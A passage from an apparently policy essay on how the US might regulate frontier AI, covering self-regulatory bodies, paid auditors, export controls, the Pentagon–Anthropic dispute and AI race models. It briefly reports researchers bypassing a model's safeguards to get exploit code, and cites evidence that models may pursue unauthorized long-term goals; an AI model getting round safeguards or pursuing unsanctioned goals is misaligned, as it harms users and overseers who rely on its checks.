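| Board | Independent members outnumber industry by two or three | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Not reported |
| Testing | Before release, including models for internal use only | Up to 30 days before release | Undecided when reported |
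| Powers | Fines and suspensions, with appeals to the supervisor and the courts | Voluntary at first, then a pass required for release in the US | Not reported |
| Supervisor | A strengthened federal testing centre | The federal government | The SEC |

Hassabis's proposed testing window would add little to what developers had already been asked to accept. In his June order, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The important change would come later, when developers could no longer release a model that failed the tests.

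Officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organization, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord instead. Its signatories promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text says "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

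On 3 December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Jay Clayton, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and is now director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines. The companies have therefore accepted auditors but not a common body to write the tests. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the agreement doesn't set a date by which the auditors must finish.

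### Objections to an AI version of FINRA

Industry funding is the easiest part to criticize. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to credit rating, where companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that graded those bonds, and the agencies lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is only partly fair, because a bond seller who disliked one agency's grade could go to another, while a brokerage can't choose a different FINRA. A regulator funded by a compulsory charge is in a much safer position than one funded by customers who can leave.

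The Council's article would still use only non-industry money to define "safe", but would let developers pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for foreign spies, a problem stockbroking never had. The protection the body would need could leave it closer to the intelligence agencies than to the public.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws a different lesson from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) thinks a self-regulatory organization can be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few incumbents. Thomas largely agrees that such an organization needs a strong public supervisor, and Ramzanali and Lenhart said FINRA depends on one. Steele and Thomas differ more on what to do before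 that supervisor exists. Thomas would let the president sponsor a voluntary version now, while Congress works on a statute.

The electricity industry shows how long a voluntary stage can last. After a major blackout in 1965, American utilities created a council in 1968 to write reliability standards, which members followed voluntarily. Congress made such standards compulsory only after another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in 2003, and they became enforceable in 2007. Hassabis expects compulsory testing to follow quickly once the tests prove themselves. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily, but Kahn reports that he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, and the 39 years it took to get enforceable grid standards support his position.

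In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier (2026) doubts that such a body would stay private and fast. He recalls that in the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" while stock exchanges governed themselves. Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the Constitution probably barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could block a model worth billions would face the same demand for government review, and the reviews would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

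Frazier would create several small bodies instead, such as one for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks under the health department. They could test and audit, but only the government could punish. This might keep each body's power in check. Having several bodies would also divide a small pool of experts, and several teams would need access to the same model, since one system can help with both hacking and biology. Frazier warns that developers might look for the most lenient body.

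Supporters reply that every regulator risks capture, and that a public board is better than private lobbying. They also argue, as in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, that fees can pay for people the government can't afford, while the government keeps the final say. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and thinks Congress will never let a civil servant earn that much. He concedes that a direct regulator could in theory have the same advantages, but says Congress has never created one that has them all.

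Thomas is less convincing when he argues that members will want their rivals scrutinized. Nasdaq's dealers were rivals too, but they all profited from the missing eighths, so none of them reported it. A dozen AI developers could tolerate a weak test if it saved all of them money. They would have more reason to inform on each other over a rule that burdened only some of them.

He also thinks compliance costs can't protect incumbents in an industry where training a model costs billions of dollars. He is probably right about the costs, but that doesn't settle who should have a vote. His plan would bind companies that deploy open-weight models without letting them help govern the body, whereas Hassabis would give open-source developers a place on the board. Smaller developers already feel excluded. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when the administration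 discussed its unpublished testing framework this summer.

### A regulator modelled on aviation

Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. According to Axios, his plan differs from Hassabis's mainly in who holds the authority. A public agency answers to elected officials, and unhappy members can't withdraw its funding.

Such an agency could still depend on the industry for knowledge, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash but took three days to do so, after China, the European Union and many other countries had already acted. Amodei's agency would be stronger than a voluntary body because it could require developers to give it access to a model, but it would need staff who could test the model themselves. If it relied on developers for most of the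 testing, it would be more like Hassabis's plan than it first appears.

### Government testers

Britain has gone furthest in building that kind of staff. It founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and hired researchers from universities and AI companies to test frontier models before and after release. The institute cannot stop a release, but its findings have been uncomfortable for developers. *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog summary of Frazier's research, cites the institute's evidence that models may pursue long-term goals through behaviour nobody authorized. A developer that paid for its own test could have withheld that result.

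The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, perhaps a fifth of the salary Thomas thinks necessary, and has attracted capable people. Some researchers will evidently take less money to do public work. This weakens the claim that only industry fees can pay for expertise, though it doesn't mean the government can hire hundreds of these researchers.

Access is a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' article says companies now grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. A tester who publishes a damaging result may get less time with the next model. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the company can reward silence with access instead of a job, at almost no cost. A legal right to test every frontier model would remove that bargaining power without making the tester a full regulator.

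The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June OpenAI asked for compulsory testing there before release, The Decoder reported. The centre has useful expertise, but it has lost influence within the administration and struggled to keep a director. It also sits in the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. Thomas would separate its testing work from the standards institute but keep it in the Commerce Department, arguing that any agency will now follow the president's wishes. This accepts a dual mandate too readily. The Atomic Energy Commission also answered to presidents, yet separating promotion from safety still changed what its regulators could ask for.

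Congress also needs its own experts, if only to write the statute. Its Office of Technology Assessment provided them from 1974 until Congress closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls for rebuilding the office, noting that six large technology companies now employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress.

### Auditors whom developers pay

The accord and the Illinois law both rely on auditors whom the developer chooses and pays. Even Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such assessments, calls the loophole in the White House deal "giant" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

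The best evidence on this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

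Measuring smoke is much easier than testing whether a model will deceive its users, so an AI auditor could be honest and still miss the danger. But a state could apply the Gujarat reforms to AI before the science of testing is settled. It could collect the audit fee from each developer, assign the auditor, and have government testers repeat a random sample of the tests without warning. The government would need enough staff to check a few results thoroughly each year, far fewer than it would need to examine every model.

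Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to report what the client would prefer. The state's audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028, so legislators still have a year to stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

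## Whether security powers tighten or loosen control of AI companies

The American government took two frontier models off the market with a letter while legislators and companies were still arguing over who should test such models. Export controls let it do so without a new statute, an auditor or public comment. This is the best evidence so far that security officials will make the most important rules for AI. But in 2025 and 2026 officials also cited national security as a reason to cancel rules, sell advanced chips to China, and punish a developer for limiting the military's use of its model.

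### The models withdrawn in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few partners working on cyberdefence could use Mythos. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced AI. The letter came ten days after Trump signed the order that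 made government reviews of new models voluntary.

The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, everything the order kept from attackers was available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Officials also had to decide quickly, before anyone knew whether the method would unlock the more dangerous abilities that Fable shared with Mythos.

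The letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department can also inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. It often sends such letters to chip companies about specific buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called it unprecedented for an order to cover every foreigner in the world.

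The department's authority was also doubtful. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, and that it had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls lasted only 18 days, too short for the courts to settle the question.

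Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. Many supporters of safety regulation would want every developer to do these things, but only Anthropic had promised to, and it did so while trying to get the controls on its newest products lifted.

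Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began with a limited preview on 26 June, but said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The federal testing centre examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company released it widely on 9 July.

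A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and noted that Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licensing. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department disable a competitor's models overnight, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order.

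Like the encryption controls of the 1990s, these restrictions applied export law to software. But Phil Zimmermann's encryption program was already on other people's computers, while Anthropic's models ran on servers to which it controlled access. So a letter to one company was enough to withdraw them everywhere. That gave the government something closer to its control over uranium plants in 1946, though it would not have such control over an open-weight model.

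### Presidential regulation

In *Presidential Regulation*, the law professors Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) describe how presidents increasingly govern the economy directly from the White House. They define presidential regulation, as quoted in Jotwell, as a president's use of his own powers to regulate "in ways not explicitly contemplated or directed by Congress". It differs from ordinary presidential influence, in which a president tells an agency how to use the agency's powers. Presidents of both parties have done this. Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make AI developers report to the government, and Donald Trump used emergency powers to restrict foreign telecommunications equipment.

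To keep a new ferry in port, the ferry agency would first have to publish a draft rule and take public comments. The president could skip both steps, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them of agencies, does not apply to presidents. Judges are also more reluctant to overrule a president who cites foreign affairs or national security.

Meyer and Sitaraman expect the practice to spread because Congress is deadlocked, both parties have embraced broader theories of presidential power, and almost any domestic industry now has some connection to foreign affairs. They also blame the Supreme Court for making agency rules harder to defend. If they are right, a company that weakens its regulator in court may then face a president whom the courts restrain much less.

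They object that presidential regulation is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an agency rule. All three problems appeared in June 2026, when the department did not publish its letter to Anthropic, nobody voted on it, and the rules for using Mythos changed three times in three weeks. Their more serious objection is that a president can choose which companies and experts to consult and which to favour, whereas an agency has to accept comments from anyone.

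Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term to both June restrictions, though neither fits it perfectly. The department that wrote to Anthropic was using a power Congress had granted in a 2018 law, but that law also exempts most export decisions from public comment and ordinary court review, so the effect was similar. The request to OpenAI used no legal power. It was closer to the deals the government made to rescue banks in the financial crisis. *Transactional Administration* (2018) describes how the government bargained with the banks partly to get around its duties to take comments and compensate owners. The paper finds such deals understandable in a crisis. But developers release new frontier models every few months, so a separate deal for each one would soon become the normal way to regulate them.

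### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began in the autumn of 2025, when the department asked the company to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such work and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

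On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that an enemy could sabotage, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflict, because they treat Claude as both too dangerous for the military to use and essential to it.

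Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the administration had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could secretly access models the military was using, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. It still claimed that the department could not trust Anthropic. Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate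 against government critics". She also noted that the department kept negotiating for a contract after making the designation.

Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had made a similar argument for the department, that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

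The fear is reasonable in general, since no commander wants a weapon that might not work on command. But it is a much better reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department could do, than to ban contractors' unrelated business. It also fits poorly with her finding that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract and that the company had no technical way to enforce them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would, because in three major cases since 2018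 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

Being useful to the military may give an AI developer little protection if it has close competitors, because a company that is easier to replace is easier to punish. In the 1950s the Defense Department defended AT&T against the rest of the government because no other company could do AT&T's work. Hegseth, by contrast, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors to choose from, according to Anthropic's undisputed account of their meeting.

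The dispute is more like the fight over encryption, when the National Security Agency also wanted a product on its own terms and a judge also limited the government on free speech grounds. In both cases, security officials tried to weaken a protection that the seller considered important for the public. This weakens the case that security control would make AI safer, because the military may want fewer restrictions than the developer does.

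### The argument that rules would help China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would slow American developers and let China overtake them. The argument became much more common after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. Within weeks, *Promoting Competition, Not Regulation, Is Key to US AI Leadership*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, cited DeepSeek as a sign of China's strength. That May, Altman told a Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership, although he had recommended licences two years earlier. In November, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned that China could win partly because American states were writing so many rules.

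The argument was most effective for decisions that the president could make alone. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in his first week, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule on chip exports that, it said, "would have stifled American innovation". Trump called AI a strategic priority when he signed the order against state AI laws on 11 December, according to *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025). The argument was much less effective in Congress, which rejected the moratorium on state laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concluded that any future moratorium would probably have to come with substantive federal rules. The companies therefore won a good deal of relief, but Trump or a later president could reverse it.

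By the following summer, Trump had taken some of it back. Critics in the press said the administration had "pulled a 180", a phrase The Week's *AI* quoted from The Verge. Competition from China had not eased by June 2026, but models now seemed able to find and exploit serious software flaws. Officials therefore worried about what foreign spies could do with American AI as well as how fast Chinese companies were catching up.

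The strength of the argument depends on the rule. California's reporting duties take a developer very little time. A 30-day test before release delays sales, but the company can train its next model in the meantime. A licence that took a year would matter more, because the leading Chinese models are only some months behind. Rules can also protect the lead by requiring developers to secure their models against theft. NextDraft's *Regulation Relegation* quotes Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator and defense secretary, as writing that today's most serious security vulnerabilities in AI come from the absence of oversight.

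The argument also wrongly assumes that Chinese developers face no comparable burden. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many chatbots to the public. These rules mostly concern political content, so they may do little for safety, but complying with them still takes time.

### Selling chips to China

Chips are the hardest part of AI for China to replace, so export policy shows what the American government does when acting on concerns about China would cost a large company money. The government began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits.

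| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's "diffusion" rule limits chip sales to most countries | Would have restricted sales worldwide from May |
| April 2025 | Commerce requires licences for the H20 | Stops sales to China; Nvidia writes off $4.5 billion |
| May 2025 | Commerce drops the diffusion rule | Removes the worldwide limits |
| July–August 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales for 15 percent of the revenue | Reopens the Chinese market |
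| December 2025 | Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill; Trump allows the H200 for a 25 percent cut | Permits sales of a chip about six times as powerful |
| January 2026 | Commerce adopts case-by-case review for the H200 | Permits sales with testing and volume limits |

Huang met Trump days before the July decision. He argued that if Nvidia could not sell to China, Chinese developers would build on chips from Huawei, a Chinese competitor, and the United States would lose its influence over them. Lutnick defended the sales in similar terms. Twenty security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, wrote that selling the H20 would help China's military.

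The payments made the security reasoning harder to follow. Giving the Treasury 15 percent of the price did not make the chips less dangerous in Chinese hands, and if they were not dangerous to begin with, Nvidia should not have needed a licence. The arrangement was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export law forbids charging for a licence. The administration later routed the H200 chips through the United States to collect the money as an import tariff.

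On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of H200 chips to China. The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China, and called such chips the building blocks of AI superiority. Their statement shows that the security case against the chips had changed little when Trump decided to allow the sales.

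Congress was more willing to restrict Nvidia, but it did not enact the restrictions it considered. The Senate's version of the 2025 defence bill contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Supporters of such restrictions can try again each year through the annual defence bill.

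The 2025 decision to loosen chip controls looks a lot like the 1954 decision to open nuclear power to companies. Officials feared losing other countries to Moscow in 1954 and losing developers to Huawei in 2025. The decision also resembles the end of encryption controls, when American software companies complained about foreign competitors. But encryption spread because anyone could copy it, whereas chips are physical goods that customs officers can seize. The government could still largely enforce the chip controls when it loosened them, and it did so because it had come to value the sales. The influence it hoped to gain was uncertain, since Chinese officials were already urging companies to buy Chinese chips instead of the H20.

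### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports of AI. In August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, China added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including software that recommends content by analysing data about users. Companies need a government licence to export a restricted technology, so ByteDance could no longer sell TikTok's recommendation software to an American buyer without Beijing's consent.

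China has applied its controls more narrowly in one important way than the US Commerce Department did in its letter of June 2026, which treated remote use of a model as an export. Chinese developers openly sell foreigners online access to their models. China also published a list that applies to every company, whereas the American letter was sent privately to one. Publishing the list lets exporters read it before they build a product, but it does not guarantee equal treatment, because Chinese officials have wide discretion over who gets a licence and changed the list while a particular sale was pending.

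China's catalogue mainly covers technology leaving the country, while the June letter concerned what foreigners could do with a model that stayed on American servers. But both are evidence against the claim that competition between the two countries pushes them only towards looser rules.

### Deals and favouritism

In June 2026, the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently even though their models had roughly similar abilities. It gave Anthropic a binding order with no warning, but sent OpenAI a request and gave it time to plan around it. Just Security noted speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic because of the company's fight with the Pentagon.

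The government may have had innocent reasons for treating the two companies differently. Fable was already public when the government learned of the bypass, while GPT-5.6 was not, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on its release since before the order to Anthropic. Both companies also got their models to the public within a few weeks. The evidence is too weak to show favouritism, but better evidence is very hard to find when deals are private. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials approved OpenAI's early customers case by case, using unclear criteria. A bank left waiting could not have known whether it had failed a security check or lacked political connections.

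The chip sales are more worrying, because the company's chief executive negotiated with the president in person and the terms included a payment. Economic Security Project has published a similar criticism of Trump's tariffs, saying they depend partly on how successful business leaders in each sector have been at getting lenient terms. A small company with an equally good case for an exemption may have no chance of getting a meeting.

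Statutes can also favour particular companies, as the 2009 tobacco law may have favoured Philip Morris. But a competitor can read a statute, complain about it and sue over how an agency applies it. The Pentagon dispute shows that these checks work only if the statute is reasonably specific. Hegseth acted under two statutes, and the appeals court still read one of them so broadly that a disagreement over contract terms could count as a security risk.

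The best defence of informal deals is speed. An agency might have needed a year to write a rule about bypassed safeguards, and a real attack could have come sooner. But a statute can also let officials act quickly. Since 1962 American drug law has let the health secretary suspend a medicine at once if it is an imminent hazard, as long as the manufacturer gets a prompt hearing afterwards. The government used that power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. A similar law for AI would have let officials withdraw Fable on 12 June, but required them to show Anthropic their evidence and defend the decision at a hearing soon afterwards.

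## Whether competition among developers breaks the historical pattern

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole industry. Tobacco and lead companies spent decades trying to avoid government regulation. If AI developers can't be careful alone without losing ground to competitors, some of them have a reason that those companies lacked to want binding rules. But the same pressure could lead each developer to lower its standards because the others might.

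### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

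A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 1. If A took full precautions, its score would be −0.2, and B could win with any safety level below 0.7. B would do so because A's success is worth nothing to it. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where B could match its score only by taking no precautions. A then wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

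If e is 0.5 instead, A can stop cutting safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. To win, B would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3, the same as it gets by letting A win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes the largest risks.

The teams behave differently if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams and both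 µ and e at 1, each team chooses 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

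Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that would probably lose anyway has little to lose by taking a risk. A higher µ makes the race safer, because skill then decides the winner and skimping on precautions gains little. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because a larger field is more likely to contain a team strong enough to win safely. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

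Knowing who is ahead increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut corners on safety. This doesn't necessarily count against transparency laws, because teams in the model learn who is ahead but not how careful their rivals are. Developers already advertise how capable their AI systems are. A law that lets rivals check each other's precautions could help them keep an agreement to stay safe, and the model leaves out such agreements.

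### What the model assumes

Nobody knows the real value of µ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that there is a single race with a single winner and that precautions always slow a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every team a payoff of zero in a disaster, and so treats the harm as falling on all of them equally.

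*To regulate or not* (2019) changes several of these assumptions. In its model, developers must complete a certain number of steps to reach dominance, and those who follow safety procedures spend more and move more slowly. The risk of a setback falls on the developer who skips them. If only a few steps remain, speed decides who gets the prize, and skipping precautions can be the better strategy. If many remain, the money developers earn along the way matters more. How intensely developers race therefore depends partly on how close they believe they are to a decisive goal.

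*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds conditions in which even the risk of a very large disaster doesn't make companies wait. Companies normally delay an irreversible investment when a mistake would be costly. But if a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, a company that waits is still exposed to the disaster and also loses the reward for deploying first. The size of the disaster then stops affecting its choice. This depends on the company believing that its own restraint won't change what the rival does.

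### Bond ratings and car exhausts

Credit-rating agencies show how competition can lower standards. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrowers themselves have paid most of the fees. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew rapidly from the late 1990s. In a 2011 study, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries where Fitch won more business with those where it won less. They found that as Fitch's share grew, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

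Mortgage bonds made the problem much worse. Banks could shop around for the best rating, and Moody's revenue from such complex products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. In 2006 it gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of them, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis. The agencies were competing to please the banks, not the investors who relied on the ratings. This is a stronger warning about AI auditors, whom developers choose and pay, than about the developers, whose customers at least use the product.

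In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how competition can lead to stricter regulation. California had bad smog and the largest car market in the country, and Congress let it set stricter exhaust standards than other states. Carmakers built cleaner cars rather than give up Californian buyers. Since 1977 federal law has let other states adopt California's standards, and in 1990 Congress brought the national standards closer to California's. German carmakers that already met American standards supported stricter rules in Europe, where their French and Italian competitors were less prepared. Vogel called this spread of strict standards the "California effect".

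The effect depends on a market that companies can't afford to leave, and it works best for standards that apply to the product. For example, an inspector can measure a car's exhaust without visiting the factory. But much of the danger from AI arises during training or when a developer uses a model internally, and a state that tests only the released product will miss it.

California's AI law has spread in this way, since New York copied much of it. But the copying also weakened New York's rules, because the governor cut back a stricter bill until it resembled California's law. When a big market sets a mild rule first, companies can ask other governments to match it.

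Amodei hopes that competition can raise standards even without a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this "Race to the Top" works in hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Something similar happened in public when Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and Altman replied that OpenAI "will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

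The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the benefits of this approach outweigh its drawbacks. Amodei concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running both races at once, and that the "top" it pulls others towards is still far too low. Rivals can also copy a promise more easily than a burdensome precaution. Altman's reply is good evidence that rivals imitate each other's announcements, but weaker evidence that they imitate each other's safety work.

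### How a race changes capture

Suppose one ferry company spends $3 more per ticket than its rival on maintenance that passengers can't see. It has to charge more or earn less, so it may sincerely want a law that makes both companies spend the extra $3. But it will fight a law that applies only to itself. A tobacco company in 1960 had no comparable reason to want a strict law, because an honest warning would have hurt sales for the whole industry.

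In the race model's example where neither team knows its own or the other's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25, which is a 50% chance of winning times a 50% chance that the AI works. A law requiring full safety from both teams would double the expected payoff to 0.5, because each team would still win half the time and nothing would go wrong.

Now suppose the law binds only team A. B's best safety level is then about 0.82, and A's chance of winning drops from a half to a third, which its investors will notice. A's expected payoff is 0.33, well below what it gets under the common rule. But A still does better than in the unregulated race, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12, because B no longer has to take as much risk to win. Restraint by one side can therefore work, provided that the other side also fears a disaster and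 takes fewer risks when it faces less competition.

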